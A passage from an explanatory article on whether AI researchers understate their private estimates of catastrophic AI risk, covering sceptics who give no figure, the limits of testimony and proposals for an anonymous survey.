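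Lists also leave out people who don't give a number. Arvind Narayanan, who appeared in the Undark episode with Kokotajlo, argues that nobody has a reliable way to calculate such a probability. A compiler can take 20% or 70% from Kokotajlo but has nothing to enter for Narayanan. According to TVW, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls the danger of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown, which also gives a compiler no figure to enter. If sceptics are less inclined to state percentages than worried researchers are, lists will make the field look more worried than it is.

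### Testimony and measurement

Almost everything known about the gap between private beliefs and public figures comes from testimony. Coxon, Kokotajlo, and Leahy and Gabe all described the views of people they mostly did not name. Their agreement is some evidence that the accounts are accurate, but each of them also benefits if others are secretly worried, because their own position then looks less extreme. The forum participant in the opening section who admitted giving low figures is a better witness in this respect, because they were describing their own behaviour and had nothing obvious to gain.

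Surveys have collected researchers' anonymous answers, but nobody seems to have compared them with what the same people say in public. The closest comparison in this dispute is between the 1–10% that 80,000 Hours published in 2017 and the median of 30% in Bensinger's 2021 survey. The later figure is higher, which fits his complaint about low-balling, but the two figures came from different people answering different questions.

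An anonymous survey of staff at the leading AI companies could be a better test if it asked about extinction within ten years, as Hubinger did, and asked for an exact figure instead of a lower bound. Respondents who had already given public estimates could enter them on the same form, with the event and time span they meant. The private figures should generally be higher than the public ones if Coxon is right, and lower if the critics who suspect fear marketing are right.
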